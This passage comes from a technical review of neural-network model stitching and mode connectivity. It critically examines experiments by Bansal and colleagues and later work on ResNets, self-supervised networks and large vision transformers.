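In that example, reordering one network's units removes the problem completely. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the same is true of networks trained independently with SGD. In 2022 Ainsworth and colleagues published Git Re-Basin, a set of algorithms that look for a suitable order by matching the two networks' weights or activations.

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish a weak and a strong version of the idea. In the weak version, every pair of networks can be connected by some reordering, which may differ from pair to pair. In the strong version, each network is reordered once, and all of them are then connected to one another. They argue that existing experiments support only the weak version, and mainly for wide networks. As evidence for the strong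 version, they report that the barriers between three reordered networks shrink as the networks get wider.

Reordering isn't always enough either. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) cites work by Jordan and colleagues, who found that activations in the averaged network can lose much of their variation even after alignment and corrected this by rescaling them.

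Linear connectivity after reordering appears to require much more than stitching. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Ainsworth and colleagues had to make a ResNet 32 times wider to remove the barrier on CIFAR-10. Csiszárik and colleagues got nearly full accuracy from stitched ResNet-20s of ordinary width. Their stitching layers could also do more than match single units. When they forced most entries of the stitching matrix to zero, accuracy fell, and they concluded that the relation between two networks' units is typically more complex than a one-to-one matching.

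#### When averaging weights averages activations

Zhou and colleagues studied what happens inside the networks along a straight line. They define layerwise linear feature connectivity as the condition that, at every layer, averaging the two networks' weights has the same effect as averaging their activations, apart from a scale factor:

f_ℓ(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ∝ αf_ℓ(θ_A) + (1 − α)f_ℓ(θ_B).

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two networks' weights, f_ℓ gives the activations at layer ℓ, and α is any number between 0 and 1.

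This property implies linear connectivity, and the proof is short. If the condition holds at the output layer, the averaged network's class scores are proportional to the average of the two networks' scores. When both networks rank the correct class highest, the averaged network does too, so it can err only on pictures that at least one of them gets wrong. If each network has an error of at most ε, the averaged network's error is at most 2ε. This bound is loose, since it allows two networks with 5% error to have an average with 10%.

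The converse has been observed but not proved. In every linearly connected pair that Zhou and colleagues examined, the activations averaged in nearly all layers. Some of these pairs came from reordering. Others shared a short period of early training before continuing separately, which is another known way to get linear connectivity. Sharma and colleagues found that, for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, this shared period needed to be about 3% of training.

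Zhou and colleagues also report that networks with this property can be stitched without a trained layer. For a pair that needed reordering first, the reordering can serve as the stitching layer, and it is one of the linear layers that Bansal and colleagues allowed. So networks that are linearly connected after reordering are probably also stitching-connected, but this rests on experiments rather than a proof.

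#### Curved paths

Garipov and colleagues and, separately, Draxler and colleagues reported in 2018 that curved paths of low loss connect independently trained networks, a property called mode connectivity. Bansal and colleagues treated it as an established counterpart to stitching connectivity. Later checks make the early evidence look weaker. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) found that Garipov and colleagues' published training script uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights. When they applied Garipov and colleagues' method to two networks with different seeds, the training loss along the path rose above 1.15. With Draxler and colleagues' method, the peak loss was between 0.52 and 1.65 in four runs. For comparison, a trained network has a loss of about 0.01 and an untrained one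 about 2.3.

Tian and colleagues built a more reliable method that works layer by layer. At each step it moves the weights of some layers slightly towards the destination network and rescales them, because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them. It then trains the network briefly to reduce the loss, and rescales again. The method starts with the layers nearest the input and adds later ones until it is moving the whole network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at least ten pairs with different seeds gave similar paths, with a peak training loss of about 0.04, or below 0.006 after extra tuning. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, adapted the method to an image generator and a small model that matches pictures with captions, and connected one pair of each.

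The method keeps the training loss low but not necessarily the test loss, which rose along the ResNet-18 path. Definition 1 requires stitching's intermediate networks to have low test loss, so even a successful path of this kind may not meet that standard. The user also has to choose a suitable order of layers, and one ResNet-18 path took about 21 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor. No theory explains why such paths should always exist.

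A path is also weak evidence that the networks at its ends have compatible layers, because the internals can change along the way. In the example with a, b and s, suppose both networks have enough spare units. Starting from A, we can grow spare units that carry s while the output ignores them. Then we can gradually shift the output from A's own calculation to s. The two always agree, so the answer never changes. Then we can fade out the units for a and b, which leaves B. Every network on this path is perfect, but A's first layer does not work under B's later layers. Mode connectivity therefore doesn't imply stitching connectivity.

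The reverse implication isn't established either. Neighbouring members of the stitching sequence differ by a whole layer, and the definition places no condition on the weights between them. Bansal and colleagues therefore call their sequence "a kind of 'path'" and describe the two properties as complementary.

### Implicit bias

The snowflakes scenario was plausible because a huge number of weight settings fit the training images perfectly. The training loss is equally low for all of them, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training reaches. If training still tends to reach solutions of a particular kind, researchers say that the training method has an implicit bias. Bansal and colleagues interpret stitching connectivity as evidence that SGD has an implicit bias toward solutions with "essentially the same internal representations".

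This would go further than the observation that different seeds give similar test accuracy. B's low test error shows that its layers work well together, and a low penalty shows that its early layers also work with late layers trained with a different set of early layers. In the a, b and s example, both networks fit the data perfectly but stitching still fails in one direction, so a good fit doesn't guarantee success. The result for disjoint training sets supports the same reading, since those networks can't share memorised details of particular images.

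It is less clear that SGD is responsible. Csiszárik and colleagues trained their Inception networks with Adam, and these stitched just as well. Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that other parts of the training recipe account for much of the effect. They added three common aids to plain SGD: randomly altered copies of the images, a penalty on large weights, and momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. With all three, ResNet-18 reached 95.3% test accuracy from both the bad and the random start. With any two, the results from the two starts were within 0.7 points of each other. Plain SGD had moved the badly started network's weights by only about a fifth of their final size, just far enough to fit the correct labels. Bansal and colleagues trained their ResNets with all three aids, so their results can't isolate the effect of SGD.

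The architecture and the data could also explain the compatibility. Perhaps nearly all ResNet-18s that classify new images well have compatible layers, regardless of how their weights were found. Training would then produce compatible layers just by finding a network that generalises, without any further bias. A comparison with networks that fit the training data but generalise badly would help, and Liu and colleagues' recipe produces such networks, but neither group ran that test. If the early and middle layers of such networks worked when stitched to an ordinary ResNet-18's late layers, compatibility would not depend on finding a network that generalises.

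## Networks trained for different objectives and with different labels

Two networks trained with the same recipe have so much in common that compatible layers may not be very surprising. The "all roads lead to Rome" prediction also covers networks with different objectives, labels and architectures. Bansal and colleagues tested this for different objectives and labels by stitching early layers from networks trained without labels, or with coarse or random labels, to the late layers of ordinary supervised networks.

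### How a network learns without labels

Supervised training computes the error from labels, while self-supervised training computes it from the pictures alone. The self-supervised methods SimCLR, SwAV and DINO make several altered views of each picture, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and train the network to produce matching outputs for views of the same picture. A network could do this by giving every picture the same output, which would be useless, so each method needs a way to prevent that collapse.

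SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, compares each view with views of other pictures. A batch of N pictures yields 2N views, and the loss for view i is

−log [ exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ exp(s_ik/τ) ], summed over all views k other than i.

Here j is the other view of the same picture, s is the cosine similarity of two outputs (1 if they point in the same direction), and τ is a constant that controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when view i becomes more similar to j, or less similar to the views of other pictures. If all outputs were identical, the fraction in brackets would be 1/(2N − 1) and the loss would be high.

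SwAV, which Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) describe in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, sorts pictures into clusters during training. It has trainable cluster centres, called prototypes. For each of two views of a picture, it computes a code that records how strongly the view belongs to each cluster. The network is trained to predict one view's code from its output for the other view. SwAV spreads the codes in every batch evenly over the prototypes, so the pictures can't all end up in one cluster.

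DINO, from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), uses two networks with the same architecture, called the student and the teacher, which receive different views of the same image. Training adjusts the student's outputs to match the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. At each step they keep at least 99.6% of their old value and take the rest from the student. To prevent collapse, DINO shifts the teacher's outputs so that no single one dominates, and sharpens them so that they don't all become equal.

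These networks don't output classes on their own, so Bansal and colleagues trained a linear classifier with labels on each network's final features. It is more common to continue training the whole network with labels, but they wanted every layer except the last to have learned without labels.

### Self-supervised layers under a supervised network

For ImageNet, Bansal and colleagues used ready-made ResNet-50s. The top network was PyTorch's supervised model, which has an accuracy of 76.13% according to PyTorch's documentation. The bottom networks came from SwAV and DINO, which both reach 75.3%, and SimCLR, which reaches 68.8%.

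The stitched networks had up to about 5 percentage points more error than the supervised network. Since the supervised network has an error of about 24%, 5 more points would mean about a fifth more mistakes, or 2,500 more among the 50,000 validation images. The claim in the paper's abstract that such networks can be stitched "without drop in performance" is too strong, but the drop is small for early layers trained without labels.

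The last cut adds little to this evidence, because a network stitched there is effectively a linear classifier on the bottom network's features. Linear classifiers on SwAV and DINO features were already within a point of the supervised network's accuracy, so a low penalty at this cut was almost guaranteed. By the same reasoning, SimCLR's penalty there should be about 7 points, unless training the stitching layer produced a better classifier than SimCLR's own. The 5-point summary probably doesn't cover SimCLR at that cut.

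On ImageNet, the self-supervised network always supplied the bottom layers. On CIFAR-10, Bansal and colleagues stitched a SimCLR ResNet-18 and a supervised one in both directions. The penalty was at most 3 points, in the same range as the penalty between two supervised networks with different seeds. The direction with supervised bottom layers matters because supervised training could have discarded details that SimCLR's late layers rely on. If it did, losing them hardly affected classification.

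Bansal and colleagues conclude that self-supervised methods are a significant advance in learning features without labels, but that the features they learn are similar to supervised ones. As supporting evidence, they cite *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos and Bethge, 2020), which reports that both kinds of network rely heavily on texture and tend to make errors on the same images. Most of the self-supervised networks also performed as poorly on noisy images as supervised ones, although SimCLR did better. These similarities are in the networks' outputs, so they are consistent with similar internal representations but don't establish them.

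The networks in each pair still had the same architecture and training images. ImageNet's images were chosen to illustrate categories, so some of the information in the labels may have reached the self-supervised networks through the choice of images. The experiment indicates that a network doesn't need the labels themselves to learn features that a supervised network can use. It doesn't show whether this is also true of features learned from a random sample of photographs.

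### Late layers that stitch but look different

Bansal and colleagues describe the self-supervised and supervised networks as stitching-connected at all layers. In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) trained three SimCLR ResNet-50s and three supervised ones on CIFAR-10 and compared the geometry of their layers with CKA. The representations were similar through the intermediate layers but diverged rapidly in the last group of residual blocks.

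In SimCLR's last layers, altering a picture changed the activations less and less, which is what its loss rewards. The supervised network's late activations moved quickly towards a pattern in which each class has its own position. But in both networks, linear classifiers trained on successive layers became steadily more accurate.

That last result explains how the late layers can stitch well despite their different geometry. Near the output, the supervised top layers need little more than the picture's class, in a form that a linear layer can extract, and SimCLR's features provide this. The two representations can differ in other ways without raising the penalty. Bansal and colleagues similarly say that the differences between their own CIFAR-10 pair, whose CKA was as low as 0.35 at some layers, lie in directions that don't matter for classification. Those differences could matter for another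 task. If the top network had to judge whether someone had changed a picture's colours, for example, SimCLR's insensitivity to such changes could become a serious handicap.

Grigg and colleagues also give a reason to think the location of the cut matters. In a ResNet, each block computes a change, and the shortcut adds this change to the block's input. SimCLR and supervised networks had similar sums for most of their depth, as measured by CKA, but their changes were not similar after the first few layers. The 2021 stitching experiments cut the networks only between blocks, where the activations are sums. CKA alone cannot establish a stitching penalty, but the assumption that cuts inside a block would give the same result needs a test.

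### Coarse labels and random labels

Next, Bansal and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 images and changed the labels. They trained one ResNet-18 only to tell animals from objects. (The paper's list of the two groups omits birds, presumably by mistake.) For three other networks, they replaced 10%, 50% or 100% of the training labels with random ones. They then stitched the early layers of each network to the late layers of a standard ResNet-18 trained on the original labels.

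Roughly the first half of each network's layers worked as well as the standard network's own, except in the network trained on fully random labels. When the networks were stitched at later layers, the stitching penalty depended on the labels.

The animals-versus-objects network shows why the late layers can't always be interchangeable. It can do its own task perfectly by retaining only the distinction between animals and objects. If a late layer retained nothing else, the stitched network could at best give every animal the same animal label and every object the same object label. It would get two of the ten classes right, for an accuracy of 20%. The first half still works, which means that those layers preserve differences missing from the training labels, such as those between cats and dogs.

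This result also limits the Anna Karenina scenario, which predicts that successful networks learn similar representations whatever their task. In this experiment, the prediction holds only up to about the middle of the network. A network can be very successful at a coarse task and still have late layers that are a poor substitute for those of a network trained on a finer one. The reverse stitch, with the ten-class network at the bottom, should be easier, because the exact class determines whether the image shows an animal.

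Partly randomised labels still carry information about the correct class. If a random label can be any of the ten classes, replacing half of the labels leaves 55% of them correct and gives each wrong class 5%, so "cat" is still by far the most common label for pictures of cats. With 10% noise, 91% of the labels remain correct. Only fully random labels remove the connection between pictures and labels, and then the network can fit its training set only by memorising it.

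The experiments on random seeds did not test networks that generalise badly, but the network trained on fully random labels comes close to such a test. It had the same architecture, pictures and training method as the others, but it could not learn to classify new images, and its early layers were the ones that fell short of the standard. This suggests that architecture and SGD aren't enough to produce compatible layers, and that the network must also learn something about the pictures that carries over to new ones. However, this is only one network, and it was trained on wrong labels, whereas Liu and colleagues' badly generalising networks had learned the correct ones.

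Even an untrained network had a low penalty at its earliest layers, so a low penalty at the first few layers of a network trained with poor labels is weak evidence that it learned similar representations. Cuts between the first few layers and the middle are more informative.

Bansal and colleagues claim that networks trained with many different methods, labels and objectives learn similar representations "in early layers", and that these choices can affect later layers. For self-supervised networks, they make the stronger claim of connectivity at all layers. The two claims are consistent if the weaker one is read as the finding common to all the experiments. But the stronger one applies only to networks whose features support the same classification task, and it shouldn't be extended to every successful network.

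### The limit on "different architectures"

The Anna Karenina scenario also says that networks with different architectures learn similar representations. Bansal and colleagues hardly tested this in their 2021 paper. They stitched together only networks of the same architecture, apart from pairs of ResNets that differed in width. Their results show that stitching connectivity occurs within several architectures, but not whether it holds between them. Bansal and colleagues also left adversarially trained networks for future work.

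The paper acknowledges that stitching across architectures requires a careful choice of stitching layers. An early layer of the paper's standard ResNet-18 has 64 channels at 32 by 32 positions. The vision transformer divides the same picture into an 8 by 8 grid of patches and represents each patch with 768 numbers. The stitching layer would have to combine every 16 positions into one patch and expand 64 channels to 768. A 1×1 convolution can change the number of channels but can't merge positions. A more powerful layer could do both, but a low penalty would then be weaker evidence of similarity. It is also unclear which ResNet block should correspond to which transformer block.

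### Large models with different training data

In all of these experiments, both networks in a pair and the stitching layer had learned from the same kind of pictures. Mai and colleagues removed this condition by stitching large pretrained vision models and testing them on new tasks. Their main task was to classify satellite images into 62 categories, such as ports and hospitals. The table gives each model's accuracy on this task with a linear probe on its final features.

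| Model | Pretraining data | Training signal | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | About 142 million curated images | Student matches teacher across views | 46.7% |
| DINOv3 | A large collection of images from several domains | The same idea, with an addition that stabilises patch-level features | 50.0% |
| CLIP | About 400 million pictures with captions | Match each picture to its caption | 46.4% |
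| SigLIP2 | Pictures with text from the web, in many languages | Match pictures to text, write captions, fill in hidden parts, match a teacher | 53.5% |

These models differ in data and objective much more than the 2021 networks did, and two of them learned from language. But their architectures are nearly identical. All four are 24-layer vision transformers of the same size class, and the researchers chose image sizes that gave each model a 24-by-24 grid of patches. The objectives also overlap, since SigLIP2's training includes a teacher–student component like DINO's. The study therefore extends the evidence to different data and objectives, but not to different architectures.

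#### Why early cuts failed at first

When DINOv2's layers up to layer 2 were stitched to SigLIP2's later layers, training on the task loss alone gave only 25.1% accuracy, far below both models' linear probes. Taken at face value, this would mean that the early layers are incompatible.

Mai and colleagues blame the training instead. The training signal has to pass back through 22 frozen layers, and it is weak because the classifier receives only a pooled summary of the final activations. A randomly initialised stitching layer starts far from anything the frozen layers can use, and the signal gives it little guidance.

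Direct matching avoids the long path back, but the frozen layers may still amplify small mismatches. A stitching layer can therefore reproduce the top model's activations at the cut very closely and still leave a substantial difference at the output. If each layer made a mismatch 15% larger, two remaining layers would increase it by about a third, while 22 layers would make it about 22 times as large.

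The repair was to train the stitching layer first for the result at the end of the network. For each picture x, this first stage minimises

‖T(s(r(x))) − T(r′(x))‖²,

where r and r′ are the early layers of the bottom and top models, s is the stitching layer, and T stands for the top model's remaining layers. In other words, the stitched model has to reproduce the final features that the top model would have computed by itself. This stage uses no labels. A second stage then trains the stitching layer on the task loss. This raised the result at layer 2 to 51.7%. With SigLIP2 at the bottom and DINOv2 on top, it rose from 38.7% to 53.8%.

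Almost all of the improvement comes from the first stage. With DINOv2 at the bottom, matching final features and then training only a new linear classifier already gave 51.4%. Direct matching with a new linear classifier gave 49.4%, but further training of that stitching layer on the task loss reduced accuracy to 33.1%. The task loss had moved the layer away from a good solution, so the original failure reflects the training method more than the models.

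#### What the self-stitch control shows

The repaired stitches did much better at later cuts. After layer 22, SigLIP2 under DINOv2 reached 72.2%, and DINOv2 under SigLIP2 reached 71.8%. The first stitch has a penalty of about −25 points by the 2021 definition, because DINOv2's own linear probe is only 46.7% accurate.

Most of that gain comes from the extra layer adapting to satellite images rather than from combining two models. When each model was stitched to itself after layer 22, DINOv2 reached 69.9% and SigLIP2 reached 68.9%. Using two models adds only about 2 points over the better self-stitch.

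Two points are still enough to show that the models are compatible at this depth, since replacing nearly all of DINOv2's layers did no harm. It is less certain that the combination is *better*. The test set has 1,612 images, so the 2.3-point gain of SigLIP2 under DINOv2 amounts to 37 images. According to the paper's breakdown, this stitched model corrected 163 of the self-stitched DINOv2's mistakes and made 126 new ones. If the two were equally accurate, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in thirty such comparisons.

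The gains also have more exceptions than the paper's summary suggests. Mai and colleagues single out CLIP as a bottom model that generally brings no gain over a stronger top model. But DINOv3 under SigLIP2 also scored only 45.0% after layer 6, compared with 50.5% for SigLIP2's self-stitch. In distinguishing aircraft models, SigLIP2 under DINOv2 scored 91.0% after layer 22, slightly below the 91.2% for DINOv2's self-stitch.

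Stitching DINOv2 and SigLIP2 in either direction gave lower accuracy at early layers than at late ones, the opposite of the 2021 pattern, in which early layers were the easiest to exchange. Mai and colleagues suggest that early layers may be specific to each model's pretraining, with low-level visual features in DINOv2 and text-aligned features in SigLIP2, while deep layers are more general. The self-stitch results point to a simpler explanation, which is that early layers are harder to stitch even when the representations match. DINOv2 stitched to itself had only 41.5% accuracy after layer 6, compared with 69.9% after layer 22, although the representations on both sides of a self-stitch are identical.

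A self-stitch can also match the linear probe by passing its input on unchanged, which for DINOv2 would give 46.7%. After layer 6, the DINOv2 self-stitch fell 5 points short of that, and the self-stitches of DINOv3 and SigLIP2 also fell short of their probes. Even the repaired training therefore either missed the best stitching layer at early cuts or overfitted the 14,260 training images. If a stitch between two models beats its self-stitch controls at early cuts, those controls may have been lower than they should be.

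Two other tests make it less likely that the stitching layers had merely learned shortcuts for one classification task. On semantic segmentation, which involves labeling every part of a scene and requires information about where things are, both stitched models slightly outperformed the self-stitches after layer 22. The researchers also trained stitching layers to match final features on 1.1 million general images rather than task images. With a new linear classifier, these layers were within a point of the task-specific ones on satellite images and slightly to moderately better on moths and butterflies. That result applies only to layer 22, where little of the top model remains.

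#### Is the translation still linear?

The 2021 experiments used linear stitching layers, and the claim that representations agree "up to a simple translation" depends on the layers being linear. Mai and colleagues normally used a two-layer perceptron (two linear maps with a ReLU in between), which they also compared with a single linear map.

| Cut after layer | DINOv2 under SigLIP2: linear | DINOv2 under SigLIP2: two-layer | SigLIP2 under DINOv2: linear | SigLIP2 under DINOv2: two-layer |
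| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 26.1% | 51.7% | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| 6 | 54.3% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 53.8% |
| 10 | 59.5% | 59.3% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| 14 | 66.5% | 68.0% | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| 18 | 69.1% | 72.0% | 69.6% | 70.4% |
| 22 | 69.6% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper elsewhere gives 59.8% for the two-layer version of DINOv2 under SigLIP2 after layer 6.)

The result at layer 2 counts against a simple linear correspondence. If the two models' activations there differed only by an invertible linear map, a linear stitching layer would work in both directions. The linear layer worked reasonably well with SigLIP2 at the bottom but failed with DINOv2 at the bottom, where the two-layer version did twice as well.

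Success is also weaker evidence of similarity when the stitching layer is a two-layer perceptron. In the earlier example with inputs a, b and s, no linear stitching layer could compute whether exactly one of a and b was 1. A two-layer perceptron can, so the penalty would disappear even though the two networks' first layers computed different things. The 51.7% result therefore shows that DINOv2's first two layers preserve information that SigLIP2 can use, but the stitching layer may be doing some of the processing.

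The linear layer might again have failed because of how it was trained. A two-layer perceptron with enough units in its middle layer can reproduce any linear map, so it should never do worse than a linear layer on the training task. Yet with SigLIP2 at the bottom, the linear layer beat the perceptron by 2.6 points after layer 6, which gives some idea of how much training and the small test set can distort these figures. A 25-point gap is much larger, but the same join had already produced a gap of almost exactly this size when only the starting point of training changed.

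From layer 6 onwards, the linear layer was never more than 4 points behind in this comparison. A linear translation is therefore a good approximation for most of the depth of these two models, though it has about a million weights.

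## Replacing a weaker network's early layers with those of a better one

The "all roads lead to Rome" prediction requires only that stitching do little harm to performance, but the "more is better" prediction requires performance to improve whenever a better network's early layers replace those of a weaker one. Bansal and colleagues tested the second prediction with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, producing better and worse networks by changing the number of training images, the length of training or the width of the layers.

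### More images, longer training, more channels

In the data experiment, the top network was trained on 10,000 images and the three bottom networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000. The bottom networks were about equally useful at the first few cuts, but in the middle layers performance fell rapidly as the number of training images decreased. With the layers trained on 25,000 images, the stitched network had a lower error than the intact top network, so the penalty was negative.

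(The paper is inconsistent about this top network. The main text gives it 10,000 images, but the appendix, referring to the same plot, mentions 5,000 in one place and the full dataset in another. The full dataset can't be right for the reported gain, because then no bottom network would have had more data than the top one.)

Part of this result was certain in advance, because the stitched network turns from the top network into the bottom one as the cut moves towards the output. If the top network has 20% error and the bottom one 14%, the penalty has to go from zero to −6 points, however different the two networks are inside. The experiment could reveal only how the penalty changes between those endpoints. If the networks were incompatible, the penalty would rise far above zero at the middle cuts before it fell. Bansal and colleagues found no such rise and describe all the networks as compatible.

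To test the effect of training time, Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network at epoch 80 with layers from epochs 40, 80 and 160, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. Longer training gave better layers, and the epoch-80 network could use them. Bansal and colleagues consider this nontrivial because long training could have changed the representation greatly. They also found that early layers matured sooner than late ones.

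This is probably the least surprising of the three. If the snapshots came from a single run, the later network continued training from the earlier one's weights. Bansal and colleagues' training recipe cuts the step size to a fifth halfway through the 64,000 steps and again three quarters of the way through. If the whole run is 160 epochs, epoch 80 falls at the first cut. Smaller steps usually let a network settle into a solution and lower its error, so the two snapshots may differ mostly in how far they had settled into the same solution.

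The width experiment used networks with 0.25, 1 and 2 times the standard number of channels, or 16, 64 and 128 in the first layer. Early layers from wider networks improved narrower ones, but not the reverse. One reason is that when a linear stitching layer turns 16 channels into 64, all 64 are mixtures of the same 16, so the top network gets far less varied input than it had in training. When the early layers come from the wider network, the stitching layer can select the most useful mixtures of a larger number of channels.

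### The same features, or only cleaner classes?

A better network's early layers could have been useless to a weaker one, because the weaker network's late layers might not have been able to use the information the early layers passed on. In the earlier example with inputs a, b and s, the layer that passed on a and b kept more information than the one that passed on only s, yet it failed when connected to the other network's late layers.

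Bansal and colleagues infer that more data, training time or width leads to progressively better representations "of the same type". This could mean that better early layers produce the same signals with less noise. Suppose the late layers classify a picture as an animal whenever a fur signal is above zero. The weak early layers produce +1 for animals and −1 for objects, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which flips the sign in about 16% of pictures. If better early layers halve the noise, the same late layers misclassify only about 2% of pictures.

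Now suppose the better early layers ignore fur and respond to legs, again with +1 for animals, −1 for objects and half the noise. The stitching layer can send the leg signal to where the fur signal used to arrive. The error is again about 2% and the penalty is the same, even though the two networks rely on different features.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) favour this second kind of explanation for successful stitches in general. They think representations fit together largely because each sorts the pictures into well-separated clusters, one per class, whatever information it uses. A better network has cleaner clusters, so it would improve a weaker one even if they shared no features.

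The plausibility of the cluster explanation depends on where the networks are cut. In the ResNet-50 that Alain and Bengio probed, linear classifiers applied halfway through the network still misclassified most images. A linear stitching layer at such depths receives no clean clusters to pass on, so a gain there would favour the shared-features reading. Near the output, clusters explain a gain just as well. In a doctoral thesis, Masarczyk proposes that sufficiently deep networks divide into initial layers that make the classes linearly separable and later layers that contribute to the task in a different way. If so, the cluster explanation could cover a good part of a deep network, not only its last layer or two.

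The gains in the data experiment appeared from the middle layers on, where either reading is possible. Error rates alone don't show which is correct. Testing the networks on pictures with fur but no visible legs could show this, because only a network that relies on fur would get them right.

### Some layers need less data than others

The data experiment also had a result that doesn't depend on how one interprets the gains. The first few layers worked about equally well whether they were trained on 5,000 or 25,000 images, while the middle layers were much worse with too little data. Bansal and colleagues suggest that each layer has its own sample complexity, meaning the number of examples it needs to reach a given quality.

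They therefore predicted that if some layers learn all they need from 5,000 images, it would be possible to train those layers on 5,000 images, freeze them, and train only the others on the full set of 50,000.

To choose the layers, they stitched in both directions. First they joined the early layers of a network trained on 5,000 images to the late layers of one trained on all the images. The penalty was near zero at layers 0 and 1, so 5,000 images had been enough to train those layers. Then they joined early layers trained on all the images to the late layers of the 5,000-image network. The penalty was near zero at layers 8, 9 and 11, so 5,000 images had also been enough for the end of the network.

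The paper gives two versions of the outcome. In the main text, Bansal and colleagues freeze the first three and last three layers, about half of the network, and get within 2 percentage points of the original accuracy. In the appendix, they freeze the five layers just listed and lose up to about 3 points. Freezing fewer layers should reduce accuracy less, so these may be different runs, or one description may be slightly off. Even a 2-point loss would mean 40% more mistakes for a network with 5% error.

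The test supports the claim about data more than the claim about similar representations, because the middle layers trained on all 50,000 images and could adapt to whatever the frozen layers produced. Bansal and colleagues themselves found that retrained layers can work well on top of random ones. The useful comparison would be a network whose first layers are frozen at random values. If it did equally well, those layers would need hardly any data.

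Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) had noticed this unevenness earlier in *SVCCA*, where they compared each layer during training with its own final state, using a score based on how strongly linear mixtures of the units correlate. On CIFAR-10, layers near the input settled first, although the top layers didn't follow this order. They then froze layers one after another, so that in a ten-layer network layer 3 would stop learning after three tenths of the run. This saved computation and improved test accuracy. The early layers could manage with less training time in this experiment, and with fewer images in Bansal and colleagues'.

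#### Transplants before stitching

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top for the other half's classes. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, but accuracy fell slightly when they also copied layer 3, and fell more from layer 4 on.

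In a control experiment, Yosinski and colleagues froze a network's own first layers, reset the layers above them, and retrained those upper layers on the same classes as before. Freezing only the first one or two layers again caused no loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell when they froze the network up to layer 3, 4, 5 or 6, most of all at 4 and 5. The original upper layers had worked well with the same frozen features, so the problem was that retraining did not reach an equally good solution. They call this fragile co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers had learned together and come to depend on each other in a way that the upper layers could not relearn alone.

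This could explain some of the 2 or 3 points lost in the 2021 freezing test, where the middle layers had to learn between frozen layers on both sides. One could check by freezing the same layers in a network trained on all 50,000 images and retraining its middle layers. Any points still lost would be due to the freezing rather than the shortage of data.

Stitching ResNets at the middle cuts carries a low penalty, even though the delicate co-adaptation of neighbouring layers would seem to make another network's layers a poor replacement. The low penalties suggest that neighbouring layers depend on things a linear translation can restore. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable, since Yosinski and colleagues used an older architecture and had to train new upper layers, while a stitched network keeps trained ones.

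They also found an early sign that more data helps by improving the lower layers. When they transplanted layers trained on the other half of ImageNet and let them keep learning for 450,000 steps, the new network beat one trained only on its own 500 classes by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% with five or more transplanted layers. A network restarted from its own layers and trained for just as long showed no such gain. But all the layers could adapt, so this doesn't show that a weaker network's existing late layers could have used the better features without retraining.

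### Gains when the roles are swapped

Bansal and colleagues treat a negative penalty as a sign that the borrowed representation is better than the one it replaced. If that is correct, the gain should disappear when the two networks swap roles, but Smith and colleagues found a pair of networks that produced a gain in both directions.

Smith and colleagues used images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In their Correlated dataset, each digit always has its own background colour, so a network can get the answer from the shape or from the colour. They trained one ResNet-18 on this dataset and three others on variants of it. The Digit network's training images had random background colours, so it had to use shape. The Colour network had to classify the colour and ignore a random digit. The Colour-Only network's training images were plain colours with no digit. The researchers then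 stitched each network to the Digit network in both directions, with the same kind of stitching layer as in 2021, trained and tested on Correlated images. The table gives the accuracies for a cut before the first residual block, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Intact | Its early layers under Digit's late layers | Its late layers over Digit's early layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
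| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

Replacing the Digit network's early layers with those of the Colour-Only network raises its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%. The reverse swap raises Colour-Only's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. If these gains meant that the replacement layers were better, each network's early layers would have to be better than the other's, which is impossible.

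The Digit network's accuracy also rises, from 97.8% to 99.5%, when Smith and colleagues stitch it to itself, even though its early layers stay the same. They conclude that the stitching layer does some processing of its own and that stitching accuracy isn't suitable for ranking representations.

A stitching layer can pass its input on unchanged, so the best one never makes a self-stitch worse, and it brings a gain whenever some adjustment at the cut would suit the test data better. This explains the self-stitch gain here, because the Digit network had learned to ignore colour and the stitching layer was trained on images where colour reveals the answer.

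The self-stitched network is therefore a better baseline than the intact one. Against that baseline, Colour-Only's early layers improve the Digit network by 0.4 points instead of 2.1. The swapped direction has no such baseline, because Smith and colleagues stitched Colour-Only to itself on plain colours with shifted labels, not on Correlated images. The intact Colour-Only network probably scores only 68.6% because the white digits in the test images are unfamiliar to it, and a stitching layer trained on such images might recover most of the lost accuracy by itself.

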